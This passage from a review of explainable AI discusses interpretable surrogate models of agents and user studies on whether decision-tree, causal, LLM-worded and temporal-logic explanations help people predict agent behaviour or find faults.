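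The part of the study closest to symbolic surrogates concerns a well-known experiment called the two-step task. A player chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second choice, where there may be a reward. The standard model of how people play mixes planning with habit. The researchers improved it as follows:

1. They identified people whose choices Gemma2-2B predicted better than the standard model did.
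2. They gave GPT-5.2 these people's choices, the standard model's results and a summary of the parcels active in Gemma2-2B, and asked it to propose missing mechanisms.
3. A second AI agent turned the proposals into code. The new model lets the balance between planning and habit change with uncertainty, for example, and adds rules for switching strategy.
4. They fitted the finished model to people who had played no part in steps 1 to 3.

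As a control, they ran the same search without the information about parcels. They scored each model by AIC, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood of the choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | AIC, first dataset | AIC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Found from behaviour alone | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Found with the help of parcels | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

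All the fitted choices came from people, in datasets of 206 and 100 participants, only some of whom were in the final test. The refined model is therefore a surrogate for people, and its success does not show that Gemma2-2B balances planning against habit or switches strategy as the refined model describes.

The comparison suggests that the parcels gave GPT-5.2 useful ideas, because the search without them did worse on both datasets. But the improvement on the first dataset is small for a model with 19 extra parameters. The researchers refitted every parameter to each test participant and scored the model on the same choices, so only the AIC penalty guarded against overfitting. With about 250 trials per person, a common correction for small samples would reduce the lead over the standard model from 6.3 points to about 1.2 on the first dataset, but only from 12.3 to about 9.3 on the second.

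A third search, using descriptions of randomly chosen parcels, would have shown whether the content of the descriptions mattered or any extra material would have prompted better ideas. To explain Gemma2-2B with the refined model, researchers would have to fit it to Gemma2-2B's own choices, then swap a variable such as uncertainty between two runs and check whether the next choice changes as the refined model predicts.

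## Turning the fitted model into an explanation people can use

A person who wants to know why the delivery robot stopped can't do much with a tree of 1,800 nodes, even if it matches the network almost perfectly. Someone has to pick out the part of the surrogate that is relevant to the question and explain it in a form the person can follow. Whether the explanation helps depends heavily on what the person needs to use it for.

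### From a tree path to an answer

Suppose the robot's surrogate is a small decision tree. If no pedestrian is within 5 metres, the robot goes. If one is, the robot goes only if it is already on the crossing, and otherwise it stops. When the robot stops, the tests along the path to the "stop" leaf explain why. It stopped because a pedestrian was within 5 metres and it was not yet on the crossing.

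Answering "Why didn't it go?" means comparing what happened with a case in which the robot would have gone. A program can search the tree for the leaf marked "go" that needs the fewest changes to the situation. Here two leaves are equally close, because the robot would have gone if the pedestrian had been further away or if the robot had already been on the crossing. The tree gives no reason to prefer either answer, so the designer of the explanation has to choose.

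The engineer can also check this kind of answer easily by showing the network the same scene with the pedestrian at 6 metres. If the network still stops, the answer describes the tree correctly but not the network.

Other surrogates explain a choice in similar ways. In a rule list, the reason is the first rule whose conditions hold. In an ACT-R memory model, the reason is the set of features with the greatest salience, and in a program, it is the values computed just before the choice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation, including decision trees, feature importance and plain language, in a study of 286 people. It highlights the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome.

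Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answered both questions for an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II. They drew a graph of how each action affects the game, and a program estimated the size of the effects during training. To answer "why?", the system follows the chain of effects from the action to the agent's goal and reports only the first and last links. To answer "why not?", it compares the chains for the two actions and reports the difference. In their example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The model estimates that barracks would be the better choice if there were three depots, but there is only one, so the system answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. Like the system of Sreedharan and colleagues, this one explains an action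 by its consequences and assumes that the agent chose the action to bring them about.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a decision tree and uses a language model to word the explanation.

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour with DAgger.
2. Take the path through the tree that leads to the action in question.
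3. Give a language model a description of the environment, an account of what such a path represents, some worked examples, and the path itself. Ask it why the agent acted as it did.

They tested this on a simulated rescue mission in a building of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the path checks only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the agent is exploring. If it checks for rubble, the agent is probably trying to reach victims. The tree contains only conditions, so the language model has to supply the purpose. This makes the explanation easier to follow, but it also lets the language model invent things.

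To measure how often GPT-4 identified an agent's strategy, the researchers used scripted agents whose true strategies they knew, and checked GPT-4's explanations by hand. They compared prompts containing the tree path, prompts containing recorded examples of the agent's behaviour, and prompts containing neither. The table shows the results. For the first two strategies, it covers situations where searching and rescuing called for the same next move.

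| Prompt contains | Agent that rescues first | Agent that searches first | Agent on a fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Recorded behaviour | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people. This was a sensible guess for a rescue mission, but it led to fluent explanations that were wrong for the other two agents. GPT-4 also invented much less when given the path than when given recorded behaviour or no information, although the researchers published the rates only as a chart. It sometimes invented more with recorded behaviour than with no information, apparently because it was more cautious when it had none.

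The path was less useful for details. When the searching agent was heading for a distant room, GPT-4 named the right room only 25% of the time. The test also favoured the method, because scripts about rooms and rubble are easy to express as a tree over the same features. The result shows that the wording step can work when the tree is good. For a neural network, any error in the tree would carry over into the prose, where it would be harder to notice.

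### Do readers predict the agent better?

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do, so many studies test understanding by asking people to predict the agent's next action. Zhang and colleagues had 29 participants watch an agent, predict its next move, read an explanation and predict again. Some explanations came from the tree path, some from recorded behaviour and some from a human expert, while the rest were mechanical translations of the path into English.

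Participants predicted much more accurately with the language model's account of the path. According to the paper's appendix, their odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times the odds with no explanation, 18 times the odds with the explanations from recorded behaviour, and 4 times the odds with the mechanical translation. If 30% of predictions had been right without an explanation, a factor of 14 would raise that to about 86%. The main text assigns the same three numbers to different comparisons. The appendix is probably right, because the comparison with no explanation had the most data and the factor of 14 has the smallest standard error.

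The factor of 4 is the most interesting of these because both texts came from the same path, yet a list of true conditions was less useful than a sentence about what the agent seemed to be doing. The study found no significant difference between the language model's explanations and the expert's, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, since the two led to different results in only 16 cases.

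People's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. Participants predicted far better with the path explanations than with those from recorded behaviour, but showed no significant preference for them. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also preferred the expert's explanations to the language model's, but did not predict significantly better with them.

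Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content, because the passages participants marked as false did not significantly match the ones that were false. The study was too small to settle this. Its estimate is consistent with participants doing worse than chance, but also with the odds of their marking an explanation as false being ten times as high for false explanations as for true ones.

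Madumal and colleagues ran a larger test with 120 people, divided equally among four groups. Each person watched five short clips of the StarCraft agent and, in three of the groups, could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The average scores out of 16 were:

| Explanation | Score |
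|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graph | 10.90 |
| More detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little from watching. The scores hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", so about 68% of predictions were right with the graph and 53% without explanations. The more detailed graph was not significantly better than no explanation.

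The graph had no significant effect on trust, and people who saw it did not rate their understanding significantly higher. The researchers suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, an explanation that increased trust would have done harm. More trust is good only when the agent deserves it, so a trust rating can't replace a test of what people have understood.

In the COGLE project, which included some of the ACT-R work on drones, participants had the harder task of deciding which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a supply mission in the mountains. The system described what each drone did, gave reasons based on the drones' abilities, and marked risks on a map. Stefik and colleagues showed these explanations after each decision, and they had only a small effect, as noted in the section on ACT-R. The right choice depended on terrain, flight decisions and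 mission goals together, so an explanation of one mission may have taught people little about the next. The researchers concluded that explanations would be more useful before a decision. Showing them then would test whether people choose better with help, rather than whether they learn to choose well without it.

### Finding faults by asking for examples

An engineer who suspects a fault may want to see particular situations rather than a general account. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request video clips of an agent driving on a simulated motorway. A user might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system turns the user's menu choices into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. It then builds a state machine from the formula and uses it to search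 the recordings.

In the first study, forty people without training in logic received about ten minutes of instruction, then matched menu queries with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options. About 90% were right on four of the six questions, and they did better than chance on the other two. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring a condition on the middle of the clip.

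In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a planted fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. Four of the eight students who used the query system identified the exact trigger, compared with one of five who watched clips chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS. If the systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the query system would occur about 32% of the time.

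Amitai and colleagues also point to the change in scores between students' first guesses and final answers. The query group's score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. But the groups started at different levels, and the scoring exaggerated the fall. A student's first answer could earn 2 points by including the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess, which could score only 0, 1 or 3.

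The recorded sessions are more persuasive than the scores. One student suspected that lane 2 alone was the trigger, asked for clips that would test this, and rejected the idea. Students who could only watch the chosen clips could not look for counterexamples. The same approach would suit a surrogate's rules. A reader who doubts "stop if a pedestrian is near" could ask for every clip in which a pedestrian was near and the robot kept going.

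### Formal symbols that people misread

Researchers often call a rule or formula readable because each of its symbols has a definite meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested them on people other than the authors. They then ran their own test with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

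Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. Participants judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. For example, a specification might require a player to reach the flag and avoid all opponents, but a plan could satisfy it without bringing the flag home. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

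Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the most important ones to catch in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

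Translating the formulas into English did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did drawing them as decision trees, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

Replacing symbols with words helps even less when the symbols have no meaning. *ReShap* uses a language model to describe trees fitted to Atari agents. The tests in these trees, like those in Qian and Zhao's surrogates, refer to unnamed numbers. Its sample explanation for Ms. Pac-Man is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This describes the tree accurately, but a player learns nothing from it about ghosts or pellets.

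The paper's user study asked 50 people to work out which action the tree would choose in four situations. This only requires comparing numbers, so success would show that people can follow the tree, not that they can predict the network or understand its play. The published questions also contain feature values in the thousands, while those in the paper's worked example for the tree are all below 12, so the participants may have used a different tree from the one in the paper.

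### Why the results conflict

Rules and concepts helped people in the separate studies by Zhang and colleagues and Madumal and colleagues, and in the Sokoban experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues. In the study by Siu and colleagues, people did worse than they would have by always giving the same answer. Expertise can't explain much of this difference, because laypeople in the *ASQ-IT* study handled temporal logic well, and experts in the study by Siu and colleagues did only somewhat better than novices.

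Size doesn't explain the difficulty either, since the capture-the-flag specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols and the longer ones were not significantly harder to check. If people can't check a specification of 49 symbols, they have little hope of checking a drone tree by reading it.

The most likely cause is the task. A reader can predict an agent's next action by following one line of reasoning in one situation, but to validate a specification they have to consider every plan it allows and look for a bad one. Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier study gives some support for this. People in that study judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they were more accurate. However, they also had training in logic and only two possible answers, which could also explain their higher accuracy. A better experiment would give the same people the same formulas and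 change only the question.

If the task is the cause, a surrogate needs to be presented differently for each use, with a short path in words to explain a single decision and a program that checks every branch to answer a question about the whole tree. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people example plans next to a specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

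Researchers are also beginning to model the people who read explanations. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people how they reasoned with explanations that score each feature's importance, and turned the strategies they described into cognitive models. These models matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning stand-ins did, and the researchers use them to explore questions that would be expensive to study with real participants. Designers could use such models to discard poor explanations early. But the models can make only the mistakes that their strategies allow, so an explanation that works on them still needs to be tested on people.
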